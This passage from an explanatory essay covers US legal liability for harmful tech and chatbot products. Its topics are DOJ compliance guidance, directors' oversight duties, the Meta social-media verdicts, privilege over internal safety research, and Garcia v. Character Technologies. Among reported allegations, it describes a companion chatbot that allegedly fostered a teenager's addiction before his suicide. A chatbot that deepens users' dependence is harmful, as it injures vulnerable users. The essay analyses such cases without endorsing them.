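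Supporters of a launch veto might ask some of the same suggested questions. Prosecutors may ask how the compliance staff's pay and rank compare with those of other departments, whether they can get the data they need, and whether the company has ever stopped or changed a deal because of their concerns. They may also ask whether the company has much better technology for finding business opportunities than for detecting risks. Ruth's company would have difficulty answering that last question, because it could measure a 1.2% rise in daily users but discovered the three-hour sessions by accident.

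Prosecutors may also ask about the incentives that critics blame for engagement-driven products, such as whether staff can meet their commercial targets while obeying the law, and whether compliance counts towards promotions and bonuses. Wells Fargo's sales goals would have failed the first test, and Microsoft's security reviews resemble what prosecutors look for in the second.

Prosecutors also ask whether a company can recover pay from wrongdoers (a clawback). In March 2023 the US Justice Department began a three-year pilot that required every company settling with its Criminal Division to include compliance in its bonus system. A company that withheld or recovered pay from culpable staff could reduce its fine by the same amount. If it withheld $2 million in bonuses, it would keep that money and pay $2 million less in fines.

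By November 2024, sixteen companies had added compliance criteria to their pay systems and three had received fine reductions for withholding pay, according to the Department of Justice's *Corporate Enforcement Note*. The sixteen companies had little choice, so the three fine reductions are better evidence of how attractive companies find clawbacks. Neither figure shows whether employees behaved better afterwards.

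The September 2024 version of the guidance added questions about AI. Prosecutors may ask how a company assesses AI's effect on its ability to obey criminal law, what human decisions it compares the AI's decisions with, and how quickly it can correct AI decisions that conflict with the company's values. The consultancy Forensic Risk Alliance wrote in 2026 that this version still guides assessments.

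The policy on charging companies has changed more. In March 2026 the Department of Justice extended its Criminal Division's approach, developed since 2016 and revised in May 2025, to all corporate criminal cases except antitrust. Prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily discloses its misconduct, cooperates and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Paul, Weiss's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* notes that the department still expects such a company to find the root cause and run an effective compliance programme. A good programme also makes a company more likely to discover the crime in time to report it first.

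On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) issued separate guidance for companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which it now calls "Super Intelligence". *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the nine-page memo creates no new legal obligations. Prosecutors may give a company credit for a programme that puts suitable resources into AI risks, even if the programme fails to prevent misconduct. Detecting a problem early enough to fix and report it counts strongly in the company's favour. Instructing an AI system to "follow the law" is not enough to prove that a programme is effective.

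The memo also says that unplanned behaviour by an AI system doesn't in itself make the company criminally liable. Prosecutors will look for wilful participation or wilful blindness, as they do in other cases. Ruth's company would therefore face little risk of prosecution over the personal questions. It could face charges if it deliberately lied to investors or a regulator about its test results, and only then would its compliance programme matter to a prosecutor. The family of the nineteen-year-old in hospital has to rely on civil law.

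### Good faith and punitive damages

A company can sometimes use its safety programme to avoid punitive damages in a civil case. The leading decision is *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999), in which Carole Kolstad sued her employer for sex discrimination after it gave a man a promotion she wanted. The US Supreme Court held that an employer does not owe punitive damages for a manager's discriminatory decision if the decision went against the employer's good-faith efforts to obey the law.

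Five of the nine justices supported this defence. They were concerned that, without it, an employer might be safer leaving its managers ignorant of the law. Punitive damages in these cases depend on whether the manager knew that he might be breaking federal law, and a manager who has attended training on discrimination is more likely to know.

The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot company that teaches its engineers about dependence. But *Kolstad* interprets federal employment discrimination law, and families who sue over a product usually seek punitive damages under state law. Even in discrimination cases, the defence does not reduce compensatory damages, and lower courts have generally wanted proof that the employer enforced its policy.

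The defence also depends on a manager having defied the company. Ruth's product director followed the normal launch process, which allowed him to overrule the reviewer. A company can hardly argue that a decision went against its safety efforts when its own rules permitted it.

A programme can still help under state law in a less formal way. A record of problems found and fixed makes it harder for a plaintiff to prove conscious disregard for safety. If the jury awards punitive damages anyway, the judge considers how reprehensible the conduct was when deciding whether the amount is excessive.

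### Why copying competitors is not enough

A company sued for negligence will want to show that its precautions were at least as good as everyone else's. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) explains why that may not be enough. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed weather warnings that had led other crews to take shelter.

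Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the federal appeals court still held the tugs' owners responsible because a reliable set was cheap and could have saved the barges. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

Competitors' practices are still useful evidence of what is practical. The family has a much better case if every other large chatbot company interrupts very long sessions and Ruth's does not. If none does, Ruth's company can say so in court, but the jury may decide that the whole industry has been careless.

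In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand described what makes a precaution reasonable. Leaving it out is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of an injury without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose Ruth's company could switch off the personal questions after the first hour of a session, at a cost of $2 million a year in lost business. The feature has given 60,000 more people very long sessions. If one in 5,000 of them suffers an injury worth $500,000 that the change would have prevented, the expected loss is 12 injuries, or $6 million, and the company should have made the change. If the rate is one in 50,000, the expected loss is $600,000 and the company can defend leaving the feature alone.

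This calculation shows what a safety team can contribute to a defence, although jurors rarely do it and some would be offended to see a company do it. Only the company can measure the injury rate before a launch. If its reviewer surveyed heavy users, found little harm and recorded why the feature seemed safe, the company has evidence of care. If she found serious harm and the director shipped the feature regardless, the family's lawyers will want to use the survey against the company.

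State legislatures can offer more definite protection. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence to certain data-breach claims if their cybersecurity programmes reasonably conform to a recognised framework. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 bans, among other things, developing or deploying AI systems with the intention of encouraging self-harm. A company has a defence if it discovers the violation through its own testing, or through an internal review while substantially following a recognised risk framework. However, only the state's attorney general can enforce the Texas law, so the defence would not stop the family's negligence suit.

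### The directors' duty of oversight

Shareholders can also sue directors and officers on the company's behalf to recover what their misconduct cost it. Many large American companies, including Meta, have been incorporated in Delaware, so its courts have developed most of the law on such suits.

The modern duty of oversight comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over claims that it illegally paid doctors for referring patients. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings legal problems to their attention. He thought only a "sustained or systematic failure" would make them liable. Ten years later, Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed that directors breach the duty if they never try to set up such a system, or if they set one up and consciously ignore what it reports.

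For years shareholders almost always lost these cases. That changed somewhat with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned the ice cream maker Blue Bell. In 2015 listeria in its products killed three people, and the company had to recall everything it sold. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety, and its minutes contained no sign that directors had heard of earlier warnings. The directors replied that the company followed food safety regulations and that managers handled the details. The court let the suit proceed. It found this defence insufficient because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream.

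In January 2023 Delaware's Court of Chancery held that officers also owe a duty of oversight, normally within their own area of responsibility. Shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, McDonald's former head of human resources, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment and of harassing colleagues himself. At Ruth's company, an officer in charge of products could owe such a duty, though her director might be too junior to count as an officer.

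About five weeks later, the same judge dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors. They had known about the harassment, but had hired consultants, revised the company's policies and introduced new training. The judge did not require these measures to have worked, because responding imperfectly to a problem does not amount to bad faith.

### The Boeing and Meta settlements

Boeing's directors were in a weaker position. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let shareholders sue, because the complaint supported an inference that the board had no committee for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss it, and had treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to appoint an ombudsman for employees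 with safety concerns and another director with safety expertise. These changes gave the board better ways to hear about safety problems, but the panel blowout of January 2024 showed that problems in production remained.

The privacy suit against Meta's leaders followed the 2018 news that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Shareholders argued that Mark Zuckerberg and other directors and officers had let Facebook violate a 2012 privacy order, which led to its $5 billion federal settlement in 2019. The trial began in July 2025, and the parties settled on the second day. *Meta Will Pay $190M, Change Policies To End $8B Privacy Suit* (Konnath, 2025) reports that the settlement included $190 million, about 2.4% of the $8 billion at stake, along with a stronger whistleblower programme, a new code of conduct and a new insider trading policy.

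Both settlements punish leaders more than the usual claim against a company does, but neither was designed to compensate the people who were hurt. Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, so the money normally goes to the company, and the families of the crash victims had to bring their own claims against Boeing. Insurers paid Boeing's settlement, so the directors may have suffered more embarrassment than financial loss.

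### Why reports to the board protect directors

Suppose the board of Ruth's company receives a quarterly safety report, and one report shows that long sessions are rising. The directors discuss it, ask the product team for a fix and check the figures again three months later. The fix is too weak, and the nineteen-year-old ends up in hospital. His family may still win a lawsuit against the company, because a jury can find that its product was defective or its precautions careless. Shareholders would probably lose one against the directors, because they had a reporting system and responded to the problem it revealed.

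The protection is strong because shareholders have to prove bad faith, which is much harder than proving a mistake. Before suing, they can usually request board minutes and similar records. Minutes that show a real discussion of safety can defeat the case early. The Blue Bell suit was able to proceed partly because the board's minutes never mentioned safety.

A reporting system also makes it harder for directors to claim ignorance. If quarterly reports describe suicides among users and the board does nothing for a year, the reports become the shareholders' best evidence. But if the board avoids this risk by not asking for reports, shareholders can claim that it had no reporting system at all. The board's safest course is to get the reports and respond to them.

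Directors are less likely to be held liable when a product harms people but the company has not broken the law. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a shareholder suit over a cyberattack on the software company SolarWinds, partly because the shareholders had not shown that the company broke the law. A chatbot company's directors could rely on that case. Shareholders would cite *Marchand* and argue that user safety is as critical to a chatbot company as food safety is to an ice cream maker.

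### Having a programme, acting on it and selling a safer product

Few of these routes give a company much for a programme that exists only on paper.

| What helps the defendant | Where it helps |
|---|---|
| Having a programme | Claims that directors never tried to set up a reporting system |
| Acting on it | The sentencing credit, prosecutors' charging decisions, *Kolstad*, negligence, and claims that directors ignored warnings |
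| Neither, in many cases | Strict liability for a defective design, deceptive advertising, and compensation for an employee's negligence |

Even in the first row, a company must make a good-faith effort, though a modest one may be enough. In the last row, an honest mistake may reduce the penalty for a deceptive advertisement but does not excuse it. An employer must also pay for its employees' negligence even if it trained them well.

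Strict liability matters most for harmful products, because the court judges the product's design, not how hard the company tried to make it safe. States differ on how strictly they apply this rule. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), California's Supreme Court allowed jurors to hear about industry custom if it helped them weigh a design's risks against its benefits. Pennsylvania is stricter. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), its Supreme Court upheld a $2.5 million verdict over a collapsed scaffold after the trial judge excluded evidence that the scaffold met industry standards.

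A safety team can still help the company in a strict liability case by changing the product. If Ruth's reviewer had persuaded the director to switch off the personal questions after an hour, the company could have defended a safer design, and the nineteen-year-old might have gone to bed. The director did not act on her warning, so the company has no such defence, and lawyers for the nineteen-year-old's family could read the warning to the jury.

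## When internal safety research becomes evidence against the company

Suppose Ruth's reviewer had surveyed people with very long sessions before the launch and found that many had stopped seeing their friends. The company could have used her survey to fix the feature. If it shipped the feature unchanged, the nineteen-year-old's family could obtain the survey in discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. Their lawyers could use it to show that the company's staff had described the danger months before he went into hospital. A company that never ran the survey would have no such document to hand over, which gives it a reason not to run one.

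### What a company has to know

How strong that reason is depends on the legal claim, because some claims require much more knowledge than others.

| Claim or award | What the company must have known |
|---|---|
| Strict liability for a defective design | Usually nothing |
| Negligence | Enough that a careful company would have foreseen the harm |
| Failure to warn | That the product was dangerous in a way users would not notice, or enough that it should have known this |
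| Deceptive statements | Varies by state; in New Mexico, that a statement was misleading, or that reasonable diligence would have shown it was |
| Punitive damages | In most states, that it was actually aware of the danger or the deception |

Internal research matters most for punitive damages, since it may be the only proof of what people at the company actually knew. But it can help a plaintiff with any of these claims, because a study may also suggest that the product caused harm or that engineers had a safer design available. A plaintiff often has to prove those points even when the company's knowledge is irrelevant.

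### The documents Frances Haugen disclosed

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021. She gave them to US regulators, Congress and *The Wall Street Journal*. Some concerned the 2018 change to the news feed, but the studies of teenagers on Instagram attracted the most attention. A slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." In another study, among teenagers who had had suicidal thoughts, 13% of Britons and 6% of Americans traced them to Instagram.

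Facebook replied that the one-in-three figure covered only girls who already had body image problems. It said that for 11 of the 12 problems in that study, girls who struggled with the problem more often thought Instagram helped than hurt. It also pointed out that some samples were small and that such surveys cannot establish causes.

These are reasonable scientific objections, but they are less useful in court. Even if a survey is too weak to prove that Instagram harms girls, it can prove that Facebook had a reason to investigate further, and a jury may ask what the company did next. Haugen's answer is that Facebook's leaders weighed different designs and "chose options that were more profitable over options that were more safe", according to Michigan Public's *What's next for Meta in the wake of trial losses and layoffs?* (2026). Two juries considered much the same accusation in March 2026.

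### What the Los Angeles jury found

Kaley, a young woman identified in court papers as K.G.M., said she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. She sued Meta and Google for negligent design and for failing to warn her. Her lawyers argued that features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and beauty filters contributed to her depression, anxiety and distress about her appearance (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

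Kaley's lawyers showed jurors Meta research acknowledging that unhealthy social media use puts some adolescents at greater risk. The listed risks included poor self-esteem and negative body image, both of which Kaley had experienced, Dinzeo reported. According to a 2018 presentation, people who joined Facebook at 11 had four times the retention rate of those who joined at 20. Jurors also heard about a YouTube memo that reportedly made "viewer addiction" a goal, and about an Instagram employee who had called the staff "basically pushers", according to the University of Sydney's *Meta and Google just lost a landmark social media addiction case* (2026).

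Much of this evidence did not come from safety research. The retention figures came from a market review, which Meta would have wanted for business reasons even if it had never studied harm.

The companies blamed other causes. Kaley's medical records described emotional and physical abuse at home, and Meta argued that she would have struggled without Instagram. One of her therapists, Alison Pratt, testified that she had never diagnosed an addiction to social media but believed it had contributed to Kaley's problems. Product Law Perspective (2026) notes that the companies also relied on Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and argued that a warning would not have changed Kaley's behaviour.

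On 25 March, ten of the twelve jurors sided with Kaley, one more than the law required. According to the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), they found that Meta had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram, that it had failed to give an adequate warning, and that each failure was a substantial factor in harming her. Under the judge's instructions, a substantial factor did not have to be the only cause.

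The jurors also found that Meta knew or reasonably should have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors. They did not have to say which, so their answers do not establish that they found Meta liable because of its internal awareness. They also did not decide whether Instagram was a defective product in the strict liability sense, or whether social media harms teenagers in general.

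The punitive award came closer to a finding of actual knowledge. On a separate *Verdict Form*, jurors found clear and convincing evidence that each company acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". They did not specify which, but California's definitions all involve a conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety, an intention to injure, or deliberate deceit. The jury must have thought that people at the companies knew something important, but it did not identify the document or witness that convinced it.

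| | Meta | YouTube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Total | $4.2 million | $1.8 million | $6 million |

A $6 million award is trivial for either company, but about 2,000 similar cases were pending. The same award in every case would total $12 billion. This is only a rough guide to the stakes, since some plaintiffs are school districts and many of the others may lose or settle.

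In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a statement from Kaley's side, quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Meta had shown "willful and conscious disregard" for minors' safety. Huamani's *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform* (2026) reports that both companies filed notices of appeal in July. Meta maintains that Kaley's legal theory is an improper way around Section 230 and the First Amendment. If a higher court agrees, the case could fail regardless of how much the companies knew.

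### New Mexico's two awards

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 for unfair and deceptive practices and public nuisance. He alleged that Meta had called its platforms safe for children despite repeated warnings from its employees and outside experts. The case therefore depended heavily on the difference between what Meta knew and what it told the public.

Jurors watched a recorded deposition in which Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said "we will prioritize safety over profits". The state's lawyers presented that statement alongside internal audits, emails and messages about features that might have reduced compulsive use or interrupted harmful comparisons with other people (Lee, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg, Adam Mosseri's words used against them in never-before-seen videos*). Meta had not always adopted those features. Its lawyer replied that the company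 works to remove harmful content and tells users that some still gets through.

After a trial of nearly seven weeks, the jury deliberated for less than a day. It found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. The state had also alleged that Meta's algorithms steered children towards predators and that its age checks were weak. The total does not show how much weight jurors gave each allegation.

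Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the nuisance claim without a jury. In August he ruled that Meta's platforms were "a significant contributing cause" of a teenage mental health crisis in the state (Hendrix, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, 2026). He ordered Meta to pay $567 million over five years to reduce the harm. Of this, $420 million is for treating young people and $147 million for prevention, screening and other costs (Michigan Public, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026).

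The judge also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined and restricted their notifications at night. He refused to ban infinite scroll and autoplay, partly because banning them only for Meta could put it at an unfair disadvantage to other platforms. Meta said it would appeal, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

Meta's knowledge of harm mattered less to the nuisance ruling than to the penalty. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that New Mexico's nuisance statute requires a company to have acted knowingly, but the older common law does not. The judge found Meta liable under both. He compared its platforms to a polluting factory, whose owner may have to pay for a clean-up even if the owner did not know the smoke was harmful.

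### Whether Meta limited its own research

Meta is accused of suppressing research as early as 2020. That year, in a study called Project Mercury, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen asked people to stop using Facebook for a week, and afterwards they reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Lawyers for US school districts say in court filings that Meta then cancelled further work and did not publish the result, according to Carrier Management (2025). *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media's Mental Health Impact*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that one employee compared keeping quiet to the tobacco industry's conduct.

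Meta's explanation is that people who give up Facebook may feel better simply because they expect to. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the study was a pilot to see whether researchers could overcome this problem, and that they stopped because they could not, according to Legal Reader. The problem is real, and it also affects academic studies. In a larger experiment published in 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues found that people became slightly happier after four weeks without Facebook, but those people also knew that they had given it up. This problem is a good reason to design a better study, but a weaker reason to stop studying the question.

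In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about the company's virtual-reality products. They and four other current or former employees alleged that Meta's lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed sensitive research after Congress began to scrutinise the company in 2021. The lawyers wanted to "establish plausible deniability", according to SpaceDaily's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025). If this is right, Haugen's disclosure made Meta more guarded about studying the kind of harm she had exposed.

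Savage, who led research on young people's safety in virtual reality, said Meta told her not to investigate what kinds of harm children were experiencing. Sattizahn said he had to erase evidence that children in Germany had been solicited, according to WCPO's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms*. A letter from Senator Blackburn's office cites guidance telling researchers not to ask teenagers questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image. Meta called the allegations a false narrative built from a few examples, and said that since 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues in this part of its business. But Meta could have approved that many studies and still avoided the worst topics, which is Savage's complaint.

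Judges have examined more direct evidence in four internal Meta documents from November 2022 to July 2023, when families and school districts were already suing the company. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* (October 2025) describes the documents, in which researchers passed on advice from Meta's lawyers. The lawyers had advised researchers to remove passages about teenagers' developmental vulnerability because government investigators could use them. They had also tried to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health, and had advised on a presentation about harmful content that researchers planned to show to executives.

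At the states' trial in Oakland in August 2026, a lawyer for the states asked Mosseri about this practice, including whether Meta's lawyers had recommended hiding sensitive research from him. Mosseri said that would "surprise" him and that he did not know why anyone might remove information from presentations before he saw them. He also testified that he could not remember ever encouraging his staff to tell him less (Yu, Schulze and Najib, 2026, *Instagram executive takes the stand in Meta trial*). Meta agreed to settle that week, so the court never ruled on his account.

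His denial and the documents may both be accurate, because he described what he had asked his staff for, while the documents concern what lawyers told researchers to leave out. An executive who wants full information may still receive an edited version and have no way of knowing that anything was removed.

The documents are strong evidence that lawyers tried to limit what researchers wrote and studied. There is less evidence that anyone destroyed findings. Meta denies it, and a federal judge in California concluded that versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still exist. Sattizahn says that evidence was destroyed, but this account has not yet been tested at trial.

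### What lawyers can keep confidential

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with a lawyer that were made to obtain legal advice. It does not cover the underlying facts. If Ruth's reviewer emails her survey to a company lawyer and asks whether it creates a legal risk, the email and the reply are probably privileged, but the survey is not. Copying a lawyer on every email about safety would not make the survey privileged.

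A state judge in Los Angeles applied this distinction to the four Meta documents in January 2026. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice wrote in support of Meta, quotes the ruling. Opponents may comment on Meta's research, how Meta described it and the fact that Meta did not publish it, but they may not reveal the legal advice behind those choices. In May, a federal magistrate judge similarly ordered Meta to hand over the original version of a slide deck but let Meta keep the lawyers' messages about it confidential, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). An opponent with both versions of a deck can compare them without seeing the messages.

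A company loses the privilege if it uses a lawyer's advice to commit a crime or fraud. In Washington, D.C., this exception also covers some other misconduct that undermines the courts. Judge Yvonne Williams applied it to the four documents because she found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought advice to obscure its liability. She expressly did not decide whether Meta had committed misconduct.

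The two Californian courts refused to apply the exception to the same documents. They had considered additional evidence, including sworn statements from employees, and found no proof that Meta had destroyed or unlawfully concealed anything. Williams refused to reconsider her decision, and in July the D.C. Court of Appeals declined to overturn it. Meta needed to show that the record "clearly and indisputably" ruled out her conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). Because that standard is very demanding, the refusal does not mean the appeal court would have made the same decision.

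The Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, a trade group for online businesses, argue that Williams' approach threatens ordinary legal advice. Lawyers often warn employees not to present a guess as the company's conclusion or write "this is negligence" when they have no legal training. Such advice can make a report more accurate, but removing an accurate finding from a presentation leaves the executives knowing less. The California rulings suggest that a company may lawfully remove the finding as long as it keeps the original and produces it in court.

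A company could go further and have its lawyers commission the research. If the main purpose is legal advice, the report may be confidential. But the company usually cannot keep the report secret and also cite it in court as proof of its care. It may also have to restrict who reads the report, which could keep Ruth from learning what she needs to know to fix the long sessions.

### Whether a company is safer not to look

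After the March verdicts, Vanian (2026) wrote in *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* that internal researchers' work "can become a liability". Tech Defused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms* reports that Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both cases, said the company's research teams once had relative freedom but no longer seemed to. Nobody has published a count of studies before and after the verdicts, so it is too early to say whether companies are investigating less in response.

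A simple calculation shows when they might. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Ruth's feature causes injuries worth $6 million a year. A $200,000 survey would reveal the harm, and the company could prevent it by switching off the personal questions after an hour, at a cost of $2 million. If the company knows of the harm and does nothing, a jury adds punitive damages equal to the compensation, as in Kaley's case. Assume for now that every injured user sues and wins.

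| What the company does | Cost if the feature is harmless | Cost if it is harmful | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not look | $0 | $6 million | $1.2 million |
| Looks, and fixes any harm | $0.2 million | $2.2 million | $0.6 million |
| Looks, but changes nothing | $0.2 million | $12.2 million | $2.6 million |

A company should run the survey if it is willing to act on bad news, but is better off without it if it would ignore the results. The incentive to skip the survey is therefore strongest at companies whose leaders already expect to reject the fix, and their users need the research most.

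The calculation also assumes that injured users can win without the company's survey. That may be wrong, because outsiders seldom have the evidence. If users could prove their case only half the time without the survey, not looking would cost an average of $0.6 million, the same as looking and fixing. Below half, not looking would be cheaper even for a company willing to fix the problem. This is a better argument for not looking than the fear of punitive damages, because it also applies to responsible companies.

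But ignorance is not a complete defense. In the asbestos case *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must know its product as an expert would and must test it. Kaley's jury could likewise find Meta liable for what it should have known. Her $3 million in compensation did not require proof of actual knowledge, and neither did New Mexico's $567 million under the common law of nuisance. These two sums make up about 60% of the $948 million awarded in the two cases. Internal documents may still have helped prove the harm itself, so Meta might not have owed that 60% if it had done no research.

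A deliberate decision not to investigate can become evidence against the company. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court defined wilful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Courts often treat this as equivalent to knowledge. If Ruth's director writes, "Don't survey those users, we won't like the answer," his message is stronger evidence for the family than a survey with mixed results would be.

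Jurors may also think badly of a company that hides what it found. They generally may not hold a proper use of attorney-client privilege against it, but they can consider a cancelled study or a public statement that its own data contradict. If a company intentionally destroys evidence it should have kept for a lawsuit, a judge may tell jurors to assume it was unfavourable. New Mexico's deception claim suggests that a company is much safer making no public safety claims that its own research contradicts.

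Research can also help the defence. At the Oakland trial, the states cited an internal survey in which one in five teenagers said they felt worse after using Meta's apps. According to The Next Web, Meta cited the 41% in the same survey who felt positively. It also pointed to the time-management tools it introduced in 2018 and its separate accounts for teenagers. If a company can show that it responded to a finding with a prompt and effective fix, it has good evidence of reasonable care.

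George Volichenko, the data scientist who had worked on Instagram's well-being team, testified that someone had told him the team existed primarily to protect Meta in upcoming lawsuits. He said the team's limited power seemed to confirm this, according to Ortutay. If that was the plan, it was a poor one, because Volichenko then told a court that managers had rejected the team's proposal for "Take a Break".

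Meta's experience shows that it is dangerous for a company to find a problem and leave it unsolved while telling the public that safety comes first, but it does not show that companies are safer not to look. A company's lawyers may still prefer ignorance if they doubt that the product team will act, or if nobody outside the company could prove the harm.

### Proposals to keep safety research out of court

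Since the 1970s, some lawyers have argued for a "self-critical analysis" privilege, which would stop plaintiffs from using a company's candid reviews of its own conduct. They argue that people will investigate more honestly if their findings cannot be used against their employer. American courts already follow similar reasoning about repairs. If a company makes its product safer after an accident, a plaintiff generally cannot use the change to prove that the company had been negligent. The rule does not protect studies done before the accident.

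A 2005 federal law on medical errors is a closer model. It lets hospitals send error reports to certified patient safety organisations, and injured patients generally cannot use those reports in court, though they can still use their medical records. A comparable law for technology companies might protect Ruth's reviewer's survey if she sent it to an independent safety body, while leaving the user's chat logs and the company's launch records available to his family.

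In the example above, protection would matter most to a company that does not know whether its leaders will act. If users could win either way, the survey would currently be worth running only if the company was at least 70% sure that it would fix any harm it found. If the survey could not lead to punitive damages, 25% would be enough. More companies would then run surveys, and some would fix the harm they found.

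However, the same protection would make it cheaper to ignore the findings. Suppose users would win only a quarter of the time without the survey as evidence. Ignoring the harm would then cost the company $1.5 million on average, less than the $2 million fix, even though it would know exactly whom it was hurting.

Courts have mostly been sceptical. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to shield a shipping company's routine pre-accident safety reviews from disclosure, reasoning that companies already have good reasons to conduct them, such as avoiding accidents and lawsuits. That argument is convincing for a ship, where an injury on deck is hard to miss, but weaker for a chatbot, because its maker may be the only one able to connect its design to a user's isolation.

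Legal protection for internal studies would also deprive the public of information. The Knight-Georgetown Institute compared internal documents from American lawsuits with the risk reports that Meta and TikTok publish under EU law, and found a consistent gap between the companies' safety claims and their own data. Without the lawsuits, the public would have had mainly the companies' version. A narrower rule could protect a study only if the company promptly gave it to a regulator and fixed the problem. This would remove the reward for ignoring bad news, but a court would have to decide whether the fix was good enough, so a company deciding whether to begin a study could not be sure it would be protected.

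## Lawsuits claiming that AI developers put growth before safety

Lawyers suing AI developers allege that the companies knew their products could hurt people and chose growth anyway. Two juries heard much the same accusation against Meta in March 2026, and they saw more evidence for it than lawyers in the AI cases have so far, including internal emails and an executive's performance review. The main AI cases are newer, and none had reached a reported verdict by early December 2026, so most of their claims about growth and safety are still allegations.

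### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people chat with invented characters, and he mostly chose ones based on *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months, spent more time alone in his bedroom and left his school basketball team. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with one of the characters. Garcia sued the developer, its two founders and Google.

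In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case proceed. In her *Order* (2025), she took Garcia's allegations as true, as a judge must when a defendant asks for early dismissal, so she decided only whether the law would allow the claims if Garcia could prove the facts.

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, which would have ended the product liability claims. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as its lack of age checks and its characters' human mannerisms, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in the conversations. Design and expression are hard to separate in a chatbot, since an "Uhm" that makes a character seem nervous is both the result of a design choice and part of the text. Ruth's personal questions raise the same difficulty, though the family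 could point out that an engineer added them, tested them and could have switched them off.

Conway also found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty of care, because the defendants had released an app whose risks they could foresee and control. She relied in part on alleged warnings from Google's own employees. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output is speech, which left the First Amendment defence open. She rejected only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

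Garcia alleged a slightly different motive from the one in the Meta cases. She claimed that the company kept Sewell's attention by using what he told it, so that it could collect more data for its models. A social media company earns money mainly by showing advertisements to people who stay, while a chatbot developer may also use long conversations to improve its product.

In her account, the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built a conversational model at Google and wanted to release it in 2021. Google allegedly refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. The two men left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later. In August 2024 the start-up announced a $2.7 billion deal that licensed its model to Google, and Google rehired both men. If this is right, Google's internal check stopped the launch, but the public still got a similar product from another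 company.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 without publishing the terms, so no court decided whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, had suggested that early rulings like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope". *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE, calls Conway's First Amendment analysis cursory and notes that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. Because the case settled, no higher court will review the ruling, and other judges may follow Conway's reasoning but don't have to.

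### Raine v. OpenAI

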